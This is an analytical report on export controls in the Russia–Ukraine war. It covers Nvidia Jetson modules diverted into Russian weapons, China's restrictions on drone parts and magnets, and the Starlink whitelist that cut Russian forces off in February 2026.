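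Even 4,300 computers would equip only about 0.3 per cent of the more than 1.5 million drones, most of them small, that President Vladimir Putin said Russia made in 2024. The same number would equip a much larger share of more expensive weapons. Russia launched about 400 Lancets in September 2025, so 4,300 computers would be enough for almost 11 months of launches at that rate.

Putting a $249 computer in every Molniya-2 for a year at the September rate would take about 26,400 computers and cost $6.6 million. If Nvidia sells half a million Orin modules a year, Russia would need about one in 19 of them. Stopping nine out of ten attempted purchases would be remarkable for an ordinary electronic product, but a buyer with enough money could respond by trying more often.

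### Banned in Russia, on sale elsewhere

The rules for a Jetson look contradictory because two kinds of control apply. Shilov (2026) sums up the performance rules in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, writing that the US controls AI accelerators but not hardware that can run AI models locally. This is correct for sales to most countries.

US export controls on Russia are much broader. Since 2022 they have required a licence to send almost any computer or chip there, however slow, and officials normally refuse it. The requirement also covers resale, so a trader in another country who buys a Jetson legally can break US law by sending it on to Russia. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Nvidia said the Jetson is free of export controls, but in its own statement the company promises to act against any customer who violates them.

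The trader may not be breaking any local law. Bondar points out that India has not joined the Western sanctions, so Indian law allows companies to export electronics to Russia. The United States can put the company on a sanctions list, which cuts it off from American suppliers and banks, but it cannot ask Indian prosecutors to charge anyone for violating sanctions that India has not adopted.

Nvidia says that it does not sell Jetsons in Russia and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". The second claim is reasonable for a module that has changed hands several times, but less convincing for the first sale, since a manufacturer normally knows which distributor received which batch. Nvidia may therefore be able to identify the original buyer of a Jetson that later reached Russia.

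### Checking distributors and their customers

Distributors are the last companies in the chain that both have a contract with Nvidia and know the buyer directly. They can ask who will use the modules, check the buyer's address and history, and refuse an order that makes no sense. EU law already requires exporters of some sensitive goods to ban resale to Russia in their contracts.

Yle's figures suggest what such checks might catch. If $108 million passed through 300 companies, the average was $360,000 per company, enough for more than 1,400 Jetson kits. A distributor should notice when a company with no record in robotics orders that many. But some orders may be much smaller, and a request for a dozen modules would look normal to almost any distributor. A rule limited to large orders would spare students and hobbyists and still cover the quantities needed for mass production.

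Blacklists work less well against companies that made only one sale, because by the time investigators identify such a company, it may have no further business with Russia to lose. The EU still lists some of them. A 2025 EU decision, published on EUR-Lex, named companies outside Russia for helping it get round restrictions, including those on drones and missiles. Ukraine has sanctioned Russian companies linked to suppliers of the Lancet's maker, one of which bought Nvidia products through an Uzbek intermediary, according to UNN.

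### The Common High Priority List

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan maintain the Common High Priority List, a set of 50 customs codes for the goods that Russia's weapons industry most needs. The highest tier contains integrated circuits, including processors and memory. The list gives exporters, banks and customs officers in different countries the same priorities, so a bank can question a payment for processors without technical knowledge of weapons.

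Customs codes are useful for monitoring because they already appear in trade statistics. If a small country's imports of processors suddenly rise tenfold along with its exports to Russia, officials can see the change within months and ask its government about it. However, the codes are broad. The code for processors covers washing machine controllers as well as chips that recognise vehicles, and a complete computer falls under a different heading from the chip inside it. Officials can use the codes to spot an unusual flow of goods, but they need invoices and product names to find Jetsons in it.

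War & Sanctions recommends that governments add legal force to this approach by banning the re-export of listed goods to Russia, Belarus and North Korea, inspecting deliveries to high-risk countries more closely and involving banks, much as governments do against money laundering. The re-export ban is the most likely of these to make a difference, provided that countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates adopt it. These countries profit from the trade, so they have little reason to adopt a ban without pressure or compensation.

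### Tracing serial numbers

Serial numbers could link a Jetson recovered from a missile to its sale. If examiners can read the number, Nvidia could look up the distributor, and the distributor could look up its customer. Repeating this for many weapons might reveal a seller whose products are often found in them.

The method needs legible markings, and makers or users can leave parts unlabelled, as the Lancet teardown showed. It also needs every reseller between Nvidia and the factory to cooperate, since a single refusal ends the trace, and some resellers are in countries that don't enforce the ban.

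Tracing is slow as well. Up to 17 months passed between when the missile's chip was packaged and the Ukrainian announcement. A company that had made one sale could have closed by then. Nvidia could still use regular traces to learn which distributors need closer supervision, even if the traces came too late to recover a shipment. This is a modest demand on a manufacturer, which would need records of first sales but not a live connection to each device.

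### Penalties and the Texas lawsuit

US law allows fines of several hundred thousand dollars per export violation, or twice the value of the deal if that is more, and up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. These penalties are severe for selling a few $249 computers, but they deter people whom US or allied courts can reach, such as the Finnish executive awaiting trial, much more than they deter traders in countries that will not extradite them.

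Manufacturers are easier to reach, but they are rarely the ones breaking the rules. Punishing Nvidia for every diverted Jetson would give it a strong incentive to check customers, but an equally strong one to stop selling to small buyers in countries it considered risky, most of whom would be innocent. It would be fairer to hold manufacturers liable for ignoring clear warnings, such as when Jetsons found in weapons are repeatedly traced to the same distributor. This would also reward companies that keep good records.

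In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians filed a group of civil lawsuits in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser over Russian attacks with weapons that contained American chips. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of ignoring evidence that their products were reaching Russia. Nvidia was not among the defendants.

The plaintiffs will find causation hard to prove. The manufacturer will answer that it stopped selling to Russia and that independent resellers broke the law. The plaintiffs must also link a company's negligence to a particular attack, which is difficult because a missile usually destroys most of its electronics when it explodes. Teardowns can show which chips a type of missile contains, but not how the chips in a particular missile got there.

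A lawsuit could still be useful before any verdict, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, including sales records and warnings from their own staff. These would show how much a manufacturer knew about its resellers, which investigators can't learn from wreckage or customs data.

### Prices, delays and what they show

There is better evidence that export controls have raised Russia's costs than that they have delayed its weapons. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods from China to Russia rose by about 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold to other countries. The 87 per cent figure is an average for many products, not a measure of Jetson prices. NVIDIA also says that a shortage of memory chips is pushing up the cost of small AI computers, so the Jetson's price is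 changing outside Russia too.

Onboard guidance would still be good value after a price increase of 87 per cent. In the earlier example of the $700 drone, a $300 guidance module cut the cost per arrival from about $4,700 to $1,300. If the module cost $561, the cost per arrival would be about $1,700. The module would have to cost $2,800, more than nine times its original price, before drones without it cost the army the same per arrival.

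That calculation assumes the module is available at some price, and a shortage would do more damage than a high price. There is little public evidence of a shortage. Military Times reported in July 2025 that Russian production of long-range drones had increased fivefold in less than a year. Production might have grown even faster without the controls, and few of these drones carry a Jetson, so the increase is weak evidence about the module's supply. The S-71M is one more indication against a shortage, because a new computer reached a new missile in less than a year and a half, whatever the exact packaging date.

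## China's controls on drone parts and magnets

China has more control over the parts that keep a drone in the air than the United States has over the companies that make the drone's computer. Chinese factories make most of the world's small drones and most of the motors, battery cells and magnets in drones assembled elsewhere. These parts have nothing to do with AI, but a drone with a guidance computer can't fly without them. Since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted many of these exports. Over the same period Ukraine's drone output grew from a few thousand a year to millions, and nearly all its manufacturers still buy Chinese parts.

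### Restrictions from 2022 to 2025

In April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for camera drones, stopped selling directly to Ukraine and Russia. DJI made this decision itself, and no published government rule required it. Buyers turned to resellers. *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, found that the price volunteers paid for a DJI Mavic 3 rose only from about $2,600 to $2,900.

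Formal rules followed in 2023. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* dates the first to June and says it covered long-range drones heavier than 7 kilograms. From September, exporters also needed licences for drone engines, infrared imagers, radio equipment and lasers that mark targets.

The commerce ministry's notice for the next round, on 1 September 2024, dealt mainly with infrared imagers, radars, lasers and precise motion sensors. It also lifted a temporary control on some consumer drones and forbade exporters to sell any civilian drone for military use. Both studies instead describe restrictions on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras. Sellers and customs officers may have applied the ban on military sales to parts as well, since Ukrainian firms found it harder to get motors and cameras by parcel post. Tollast (2025),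 in *Drones*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, also mentions reports that Chinese authorities pressed companies to limit sales to Ukraine. Such pressure leaves buyers no legal text to check or appeal against.

In October 2024 China used a third method, sanctions on a single customer. It cut off battery supplies to Skydio, the largest American drone maker and a supplier to the US military, over the company's sales to Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries until the spring of 2025. Because officials had named the buyer, they did not have to distinguish drone batteries from other batteries. This method works badly against an army that buys through hundreds of small traders.

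China restricted raw materials as well. From August 2023 exporters needed licences for gallium and germanium. Thermal cameras use germanium in their lenses, and China produces more than 80 per cent of it. From December 2023 exporters also needed licences for some kinds of graphite, which battery makers use. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and of all dual-use goods to American military users. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths and some magnets that contain them. In October it announced similar controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign products with a Chinese rare-earth content above 0.1 per cent.

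### The drone rule of November 2026

China's latest rule on drone exports took effect on 18 November 2026. The official text, Xinhua's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026), uses the Wassenaar Arrangement's entry number for drones, 9A012, although China is not a member of the arrangement. Several of the rule's limits for complete drones are looser than the Western ones.

| Type of drone | Chinese limit | Wassenaar or MTCR limit |
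|---|---|---|
| Flies beyond the operator's sight | 3 hours or more | 1 hour or more |
| The same, and copes with gusts of 46.3 km/h | 30 minutes to 3 hours | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Carries spraying equipment | More than 80 litres | More than 20 litres |
| Flies long distances | 300 km or more | 300 km or more |

A typical FPV drone, with 15 minutes of flight, is below all of these limits. The limits on components matter more for the war. Exporters now need a licence for drone engines above 16 kilowatts, jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust, and any autopilot specially designed for a drone. They also need one for some radios designed for drones on the list, including those that let one ground station control more than ten drones.

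According to the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, the rule also covers electric motors of 3 kilowatts or more, and software and technology for autonomous navigation and swarms. It therefore goes further on autonomy than the MTCR and Wassenaar drone entries. But FPV drones generally use smaller motors, so the rule does not cover the motors that both armies buy in the largest numbers. The autopilot entry has no performance threshold and could include a hobby drone's flight controller, depending on how officials interpret "specially designed".

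The rule is only partly a tightening, though DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) presents it as one. China's commerce ministry explained that some once-advanced drones are now consumer goods, and it promised to approve applications that meet the rules. Exporters can sell some low-risk items, such as the drones in the table's second row, after simply registering the sale.

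Ukraine welcomed the rule, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says the list includes engines for Russia's Geran attack drones. But China can still approve those sales, as Vivdych points out in *Licensed, not banned* (2026). Drone engines had already needed a licence since September 2023, yet a July 2025 Reuters investigation, cited by the Snake Island Institute, found Chinese engines still reaching Russia under false descriptions. The new rule is too recent for trade figures to show whether officials enforce it better than the earlier requirement.

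### What is in force now

China has suspended some of its broadest controls as part of a trade truce with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October 2025 measures by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Later that month it did the same for the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

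| Restriction | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and parts above the new limits | Licence | In force |
| Seven rare earths and some magnets | Licence | In force |
| Five more rare earths, foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, some battery and graphite items | Licence | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Ban in principle | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
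| Dual-use goods for US military users | Ban | In force |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on American military users never lapsed. So a US maker of civilian thermal cameras can currently apply for Chinese germanium, but a supplier to the US Army cannot legally obtain it for Army work.

The April 2025 licence requirements also remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to magnets to keep them strong when hot. *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, includes neodymium among the elements China restricted that April, but neodymium is not one of the seven listed elements. A neodymium magnet needs a licence only if it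 contains one of those seven.

### What Ukrainian manufacturers report

The Snake Island Institute surveyed 30 manufacturers with a Ukrainian trade association, and interviewed 13 manufacturers and other people in the industry. Of the 30 firms surveyed, 29 imported components from China, 12 reported delayed deliveries from there, and 7 reported customs and logistics problems. The sample is small for an industry of more than 500 firms, and it includes makers of ground robots and jamming equipment. The trade association also has an interest in showing that its members need investment.

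The institute says that 23 of the firms would abandon Chinese parts if competitive alternatives became available, but the question printed in the study was only whether the firms planned to phase those parts out. Few of the firms could do so soon.

Customs figures suggest that China's share of Ukraine's imported drone components, by value, fell from about 89 per cent in the first five months of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. Most of the rest in 2025 came from the European Union. However, Ukrainian firms also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in Poland and other countries, and some of those parts may be recorded as European.

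The figures also leave out much of the trade. Ukraine imported drone components worth $135 million in 2024, nearly eight times as much as in 2023. It built roughly two million drones that year, so the imports come to less than $70 per drone, too little to cover the motors, electronics, camera and battery of even a cheap one. Many parts must have entered under other customs headings. Lithium-ion cells and packs, for instance, are counted separately, and that count rose from 23 million to 56 million pieces. The fall to 38 per cent is probably real for goods declared as drone components, but it is weak evidence of a similar fall for the whole drone.

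A buyer's purchases from China can hold steady even when there is a real fall in China's share of its imports. If total imports grow by a factor of 2.3 while China's share drops from 89 to 38 per cent, the buyer still spends about as much in China as before.

Prices rose most when parts became scarce. Manufacturers reported in February 2024 that some components had tripled in price and Chinese flight controllers were very hard to get. High-end infrared modules on the US market went from $400–500 to more than $1,500. Buying through a third country raises costs much less than shortages do. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, puts the extra cost at 1 to 2 per cent and considers the delay a bigger problem.

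### How output grew into the millions

Ukraine built an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022. It assembled about 600,000 FPV drones in 2023, according to Tollast, and by early 2025 a deputy defence minister put FPV output at up to 200,000 a month. The growth was mainly in assembly. The defence ministry said that Ukrainian firms had assembled 95 per cent of the drones it supplied in 2024, a figure that counts drones regardless of where their parts came from.

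Some production of drone parts has moved to Ukraine. More than 85 per cent of the surveyed firms make their own frames or buy them from other Ukrainian companies. Ukrainian firms also assemble battery packs from cells made by Samsung and other non-Chinese companies, and sell them for $90 to $130, about the same price as foreign packs.

Chinese electronics are harder to replace. Ukrainian companies assemble flight controllers with European and Japanese processors and sensors, but they order most complex circuit boards from China. They also depend on one Chinese chip that overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video. The chip is cheap, and Western companies don't make an equivalent because the market is too small. At least four Ukrainian firms make thermal cameras, but some use Chinese sensors and lenses. By some estimates, about 90 per cent of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are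 still Chinese.

Motor-G, a Ukrainian start-up, makes nearly 100,000 drone motors a month, possibly more than any other factory in Europe. If all 400,000 drones in Ukraine's monthly target were four-motor FPV drones, they would need 1.6 million motors, of which Motor-G could supply about 6 per cent. The company imports its magnets, copper wire and winding machines, largely from China. Ukrainian tax law makes it less attractive to produce components domestically, because finished components enter the country free of value-added tax while materials such as motor magnets do not.

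Output and dependence could therefore rise together. Making more drones required more imported parts, and Chinese controls made those parts slower and more expensive to buy without cutting them off. Output might have been higher without the controls, but the survey did not measure lost production, and Ukrainian manufacturers were also short of money. In August 2026 Ukraine reportedly secured an EU exemption to buy Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026). Fulco concludes in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine has drastically reduced its dependence since 2022 but can't yet replace some essential parts at the scale and cost it needs.

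### The flow of parts to Russia

China says its restrictions apply to both Russia and Ukraine. Tollast found that Chinese drone components kept reaching Russia in growing quantities but became harder for Ukraine to get. The Snake Island Institute cites reports that in 2023 and 2024, 97 Chinese suppliers exported at least $67 million worth of parts and materials, including engines, microchips, camera lenses and carbon fibre, to Russian drone producers that were already under sanctions.

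A widely quoted comparison of China's drone sales to Russia and Ukraine leaves out most of Ukraine's purchases, because it counts only direct sales of complete drones and Ukraine bought most of its Chinese drones through other countries. Tollast writes that China shipped drones worth $14.5 million directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times as much as to Ukraine. CSIS gives the same amount for 2023, against $200,000 for Ukraine. The year was probably 2023, because Tollast's source is a newspaper article from September 2023. Ukraine's prime minister said that year that the country was buying 60 per cent of DJI's production, which would have cost far more than $200,000.

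Russian companies have also bought the means to make motors. The founder of the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones was negotiating for a Chinese factory's whole output, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory. Babenko heard from another Chinese manufacturer that it suddenly had motors to spare because its big Russian customer had bought the production lines to move them to Russia. Both stories come from Ukrainian competitors, and Babenko's is secondhand. If they are typical, a Chinese licence requirement for finished motors would affect Russia less now than in 2023, although the relocated lines would still need magnets.

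### Two ways of counting Chinese parts

CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* states that nearly every drone in the war depends on China, but in Bondar's count of AI-relevant parts in Russian drones, Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent. The CSIS claim is about carbon fibre, magnets, battery cells and other materials, which Bondar's count leaves out. By Bondar's method, a drone with an American computer, a Japanese camera chip and four Chinese motors has no Chinese parts, even though it can't fly without those motors.

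Bondar also counts parts by where their maker is headquartered, which can hide production in China. For example, the Molniya's flight controller uses a processor from STMicroelectronics, and Tollast notes that the company has expanded chip production in China. In a US government survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their own products contained chips made in China.

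FDD puts China's share of the electronics in Russian drones at nearly 80 per cent but does not explain how it got that figure. The figure may be based on where the parts were made, or may include simpler electronics than Bondar counted. Without a stated method, it can't count as evidence against her result.

If the United States and its allies could keep every processor they control from reaching Russia, Russia would have to fly many of its drones without AI or find other chips. It would have trouble building the drones at all if China stopped supplying motors, batteries and magnets.

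### How much magnet a drone fleet needs

An electric motor turns because current in its copper coils pushes against permanent magnets. Drone makers use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are very strong for their weight. Ferrite magnets are cheaper and don't corrode, but they are too weak for a motor that has to lift its own weight. Drone makers therefore depend heavily on neodymium magnets, and China makes about 90 per cent of the world's sintered magnets, the main type, according to CSIS.

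The quantities are small. Each small motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of magnet, and Ukraine hoped to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. With four motors each:

4.5 million drones × 4 motors = 18 million motors

18 million motors × 5 to 15 grams = 90 to 270 tonnes

China made an estimated 300,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2024. If that was 90 per cent of world output, the world total was about 333,000 tonnes, and Ukraine's 4.5 million FPV drones would need between 0.03 and 0.08 per cent of it. The lower estimate is 90 tonnes, the same amount that a wind farm of 300 turbines would use at 300 kilograms of magnet per turbine.

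Magnets therefore do badly on separability. An inspector looking for military sales would have to search an enormous trade in parts for cars, turbines and household appliances, and a buyer could meet an army's needs by diverting a tiny fraction of it. Restricting the whole trade is easier but hurts civilian customers. After China began requiring export licences in April 2025, carmakers slowed production, and some defence contractors reported being offered samarium, another magnet metal, at sixty times the normal price.

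Complete drone motors are easier to identify than loose magnets, so a licensing office would do better to start with motors. It would still have to distinguish weapons workshops from hobbyists and makers of camera drones. Suppliers have no control over either motors or magnets after the sale.

Drones use a negligible share of the magnets China makes, but they could need a large share of Europe's output. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced could need 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. European factories were expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025. The drones would need almost 30 per cent of that and would compete for it with carmakers, which had already placed the first orders.

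### The price and time of doing without China

Three of the 18 experts Tollast interviewed said that avoiding Chinese suppliers raised the price of certain components up to tenfold, and one of them gave that figure for motor magnets. Taiwanese researchers found a similar ratio for some video transmission chips. The price difference was smaller for other parts. In 2025, a flight controller and speed controller that comply with US restrictions on Chinese parts cost at least $180 together, while a comparable Chinese set cost $70.

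When the price of one component rises tenfold, the price of the whole drone rises by a smaller proportion. If the magnets in one motor cost $1, a tenfold increase would add $9 per motor, or $36 for a drone with four motors. That is about 7 per cent of the price of a $500 drone. The more expensive controllers would add another $110, bringing the total to about $650. An army at war could pay that if enough parts were available.

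Building the capacity to make a part in volume takes longer than making one that works. Allan Evans, who runs the American company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that almost anyone can build a motor, but that making 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable cost is a manufacturing skill the Chinese have spent 30 years improving. Motor-G needed a year and a half to start mass production, using Chinese magnets and machines. Skydio's shortage lasted about half a year, and several large producers of battery cells are in South Korea and Japan.

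Chinese magnets would take the longest to replace, because a new industry needs mines, refineries and factories. American production in 2025 was enough for only about 10 per cent of US demand, and a large rare-earth mine planned in Norway will not be in full operation before 2030. Several of Tollast's interviewees saw no quick solution.

A stockpile could cover part of that gap. CSIS recommends modest reserves of magnets and battery materials, and a modest reserve of magnets would be enough for drones. The 270 tonnes in the upper estimate would fit on about eleven lorries and would supply Ukraine's 2025 drone programme for a year, as long as motor makers still wanted magnets of the same shape and size.

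## The Starlink cut-off of February 2026

Unlike a motor or a magnet, which works for whoever holds it, a satellite terminal is useless without its network. Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, the American company Elon Musk runs. SpaceX never officially sold it in Russia, yet by January 2026 Russian troops were using smuggled terminals along the front and on attack drones. SpaceX cut off their access within about ten days of a Ukrainian request.

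### How Russian troops came to rely on it

From 2022, Ukraine's army built much of its command system on Starlink. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), Russian front-line troops had contraband terminals as early as 2023. Volunteers helped supply units with terminals brought in through third countries, although Russia's defence ministry never formally approved their use. dev.ua's *Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped by 75% after terminal verification* reports that a shop in the occupied city of Kreminna had been selling them to soldiers since 2024.

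SpaceX blocks Starlink over Russia, but the terminals worked in occupied Ukraine. Russian drone crews used them to stream video to headquarters far behind the front, where commanders watched it and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message.

In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drone operations. Ukrainian forces had many more unregistered terminals than the Russians did. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites an estimate of 200,000 terminals in Ukraine, fewer than half of them bought through official channels. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* gives the official figure of more than 50,000, which probably leaves out most private purchases.

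### What it added to the Molniya and the BM-35

An ordinary Molniya has an average range of about 30 kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Rubicon reportedly began flying Molniya-2s with Starlink in early November 2025. By January Russian drones were attacking trucks, fuel tankers and a bus on and around a main supply road. Rubicon said these attacks took place 26 to more than 70 kilometres from the front, and the institute says the deepest reached about 100 kilometres. CEPA, a Washington think tank, mentions a reported Molniya-2 flight of more than 230 kilometres in December.

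Starlink does not explain all of this gain, because some of these Molniyas also carried extra batteries. A terminal lets a low-flying drone stay connected where hills or the horizon would block ordinary radio, but it does not give the drone more energy.

The BM-35, a larger petrol-powered drone, first appeared with Starlink on 15 January 2026. Russian sources claim a range of 500 kilometres, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) reports recorded flights of up to 200 kilometres. In late January these drones hit what seem to have been decoy F-16s at an airfield about 200 kilometres from the front.

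Starlink is hard to jam because a terminal keeps switching between moving satellites. According to Ukrainska Pravda, a jammer needs a strong signal very close to the terminal. Ukrainian listening posts also could not pick up the satellite link as they would an ordinary radio link. A pilot could therefore fly the drone low by hand, all the way to a moving vehicle, without any AI on board.

### The speed limit

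On 27 January drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed five or six people. The attack was Ukraine's public reason for acting, though the drones may not have used Starlink. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence ministry, thought they had probably used mesh modems, but that Starlink was possible. On 29 January Fedorov, who had become defence minister that month, thanked SpaceX for its quick response.

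Terminals soon began to show a warning that they were moving too fast, and then lost their connection. Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser* indicates that users first reported this on 30 January, the day before Beskrestnov confirmed the restriction. The Institute for the Study of War dates the measure to 1 February, the day Musk confirmed it.

Published figures for the speed limit range from 70 to 90 kilometres an hour. The Record called 75 a preliminary figure, and Osborne's *SpaceX, Ukraine Unveil Methods To Prevent Russian Drone Starlink Use* gives the same number. Ukrainska Pravda and Meduza both report a cut-off after two minutes above 90. This is the most specific version and matches Russian users' complaints. SpaceX may also have changed the setting. A Russian blogger put the BM-35's speed at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, above all of these limits. With a two-minute allowance,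 it would have flown 5 to 7 kilometres before losing its link.

The exact speed limit matters more for Ukraine's own drones. Its sea drones cruise at about 45 kilometres an hour and can reach 78, so they could use their full speed under a limit of 90 but not 75. Some Ukrainian bomber drones and mid-range attack drones fly faster than either limit. DroneXL, citing a social media account, reported that the limit could be lifted for officially registered military terminals, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine told users in *Countering russian drones* that approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly.

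Russian engineers had got around an earlier limit of about 40 kilometres an hour by falsifying the speed their terminals reported. Starlink now reportedly calculates the speed from its satellites, which is harder to falsify. Beskrestnov nevertheless called the new limit an emergency measure, and it did not affect stationary terminals in trenches and command posts.

### The whitelist

A whitelist is a register of the only devices allowed to receive service. It suited Ukraine because officials only had to identify friendly terminals. They did not have to find the Russian ones, which looked the same and were often only a few kilometres away. A blacklist would have let each newly smuggled terminal work until somebody noticed it.

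Fedorov announced the government's decision on 2 February. Owners had to supply up to three numbers: the kit number on the box, the terminal identifier shown in the Starlink app, and the customer account number. Communications officers entered military terminals in Delta, the army's battlefield information system. Businesses applied through a government website. Civilians had to go to a public service centre with identity papers, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all.

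The ministry passed the approved numbers to SpaceX in batches. The first batch covered every terminal submitted by the end of 3 February, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*. Russian bloggers reported a mass failure on 4 February, and on 5 February Fedorov announced that the first approved terminals were working and the Russian ones were not. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, from the Polish government-funded institute OSW, also gives 5 February. The main cut-off therefore most likely happened on the night of 4–5 February. Accounts that put it in late January or on 1 February seem to refer to the speed limit.

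Russian agents then tried to pay or pressure Ukrainians to register terminals for them. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successes, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Ukrainian hackers exploited the demand with a fake registration service that collected almost $6,000 and the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals. Registration in a Ukrainian's name may not help for long. The military analyst Ivan Stupak pointed out in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* that SpaceX can still see when a terminal is on the Russian side of the front. A Starlink terminal cannot work without revealing its position, whereas AI chips would need new features to reveal theirs.

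The register also has to be updated as terminals change hands. Since June, owners have had ten days to report a transfer to the state, according to SUD.UA's *Starlink owners are required to report the transfer of the terminal* (2026).

### The cost to Ukrainian users

Unregistered Ukrainian terminals also stopped working. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov calls on commanders to verify their Starlink terminals* (2026) shows that Fedorov was still asking commanders to send in their terminal numbers on the morning of 4 February, hours after the first list had closed. A soldier quoted in TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* confirmed that some military terminals had gone offline. Approval could take 48 hours, and owners could not check whether their terminal was on the list. Power cuts from Russian strikes lengthened the queues at the service centres.

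Many soldiers had bought their terminals themselves or received them from volunteers. Earlier attempts to count the terminals had failed because these soldiers feared that the army would confiscate any they declared. This time the ministry promised that private terminals would remain private property.

Beskrestnov said the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered. But he was responsible for the project, and traffic figures suggest that Ukrainians had more trouble at first. Doug Madory of Kentik, an internet-monitoring company, found that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by 75 per cent after registration began. If Ukrainians had many more unregistered terminals than Russians did, a large part of the fall was probably due to Ukrainian civilians and soldiers waiting for approval.

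### The effects on Russian forces

The best-supported effect is the loss of live video. Fedorov said the number of Russian video streams from the front fell to an eleventh of its previous level, and that Ukraine was intercepting much more radio traffic. His figures come from one side, but soldiers described the same change. A deputy battalion commander near Lyman says in The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* that Russian drone pilots now have to report by radio and that he can listen in.

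Russian commentators who support the war also described serious disruption. Alexander Sladkov, a well-known war correspondent, wrote that control over the fighting had fallen back to its 2022 level in some sectors. Another commentator reported that most command posts had no video. These writers have little reason to invent a Russian setback, though some were raising money for replacement equipment. A deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the drone forces were as effective as before, and the commentators ridiculed his statement. Pro-Ukrainian partisans claimed that Russian units killed 12 of their own men in the confusion, but this remains unverified.

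Strikes far behind the front seem to have dropped sharply. The Insider found that Rubicon had published no videos of them since the start of February. The Institute for the Study of War notes more cautiously that Rubicon kept publishing strikes but stopped giving their locations after 4 February, which secrecy could explain. However, Ukrainian soldiers noticed that the Molniya drones that had been attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region were gone. Andriy Biletsky, a Ukrainian commander, estimated that Russian strikes had become 20 to 40 per cent less effective.

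The number of ground attacks is much weaker evidence. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and at most 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. But the daily average for January and February was about 180, so 1 February was exceptional and the following week was fairly normal. The fall also began two days before the whitelist took effect.

Ukraine then made its largest gains since 2023. Estimates for the first few days of its February offensive range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres, and Ukrainian media later reported up to 300. The estimates differ partly over what counts as recapture. OSW notes that some observers thought Russia had never fully held certain villages near Zaporizhzhia. The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine took more land than it lost over the last two weeks of February.

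The cut-off probably helped Ukraine gain ground, and NATO officials directly linked the two. But it applied along the whole front, while the gains were concentrated in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions, where Ukraine had moved large forces. During the first week, Russian troops advanced towards Sloviansk and captured the town of Shakhove. A Ukrainian soldier near Vovchansk told CEPA's correspondent that little had changed there. In August, Reuters was still calling the cut-off one of several factors.

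Russian infantry may also depend on Starlink less than Ukrainian troops do. The Kyiv Independent argues that scattered assaults by expendable soldiers need little internet, while The Insider argues that small groups can infiltrate enemy lines only with constant guidance. Russia's continuing advances suggest that many assaults could go ahead without Starlink, although piloted strikes on moving vehicles far behind the front could not easily do so.

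### Russia's substitutes

Russian troops had some communications back within days, though not of the same quality.

| Substitute | When reports describe it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Radios, field telephones and cable | First weeks of February | Easy to intercept or slow to lay |
| Yamal and Express satellites | Mass deliveries by 9 February | Large dishes, low speed, long delay |
| Mesh modems on drones | In use before the cut-off, then more widely | A chain of drones must stay in the air |
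| Balloons and airships | Tests and proposals from February | No sign of large-scale use |
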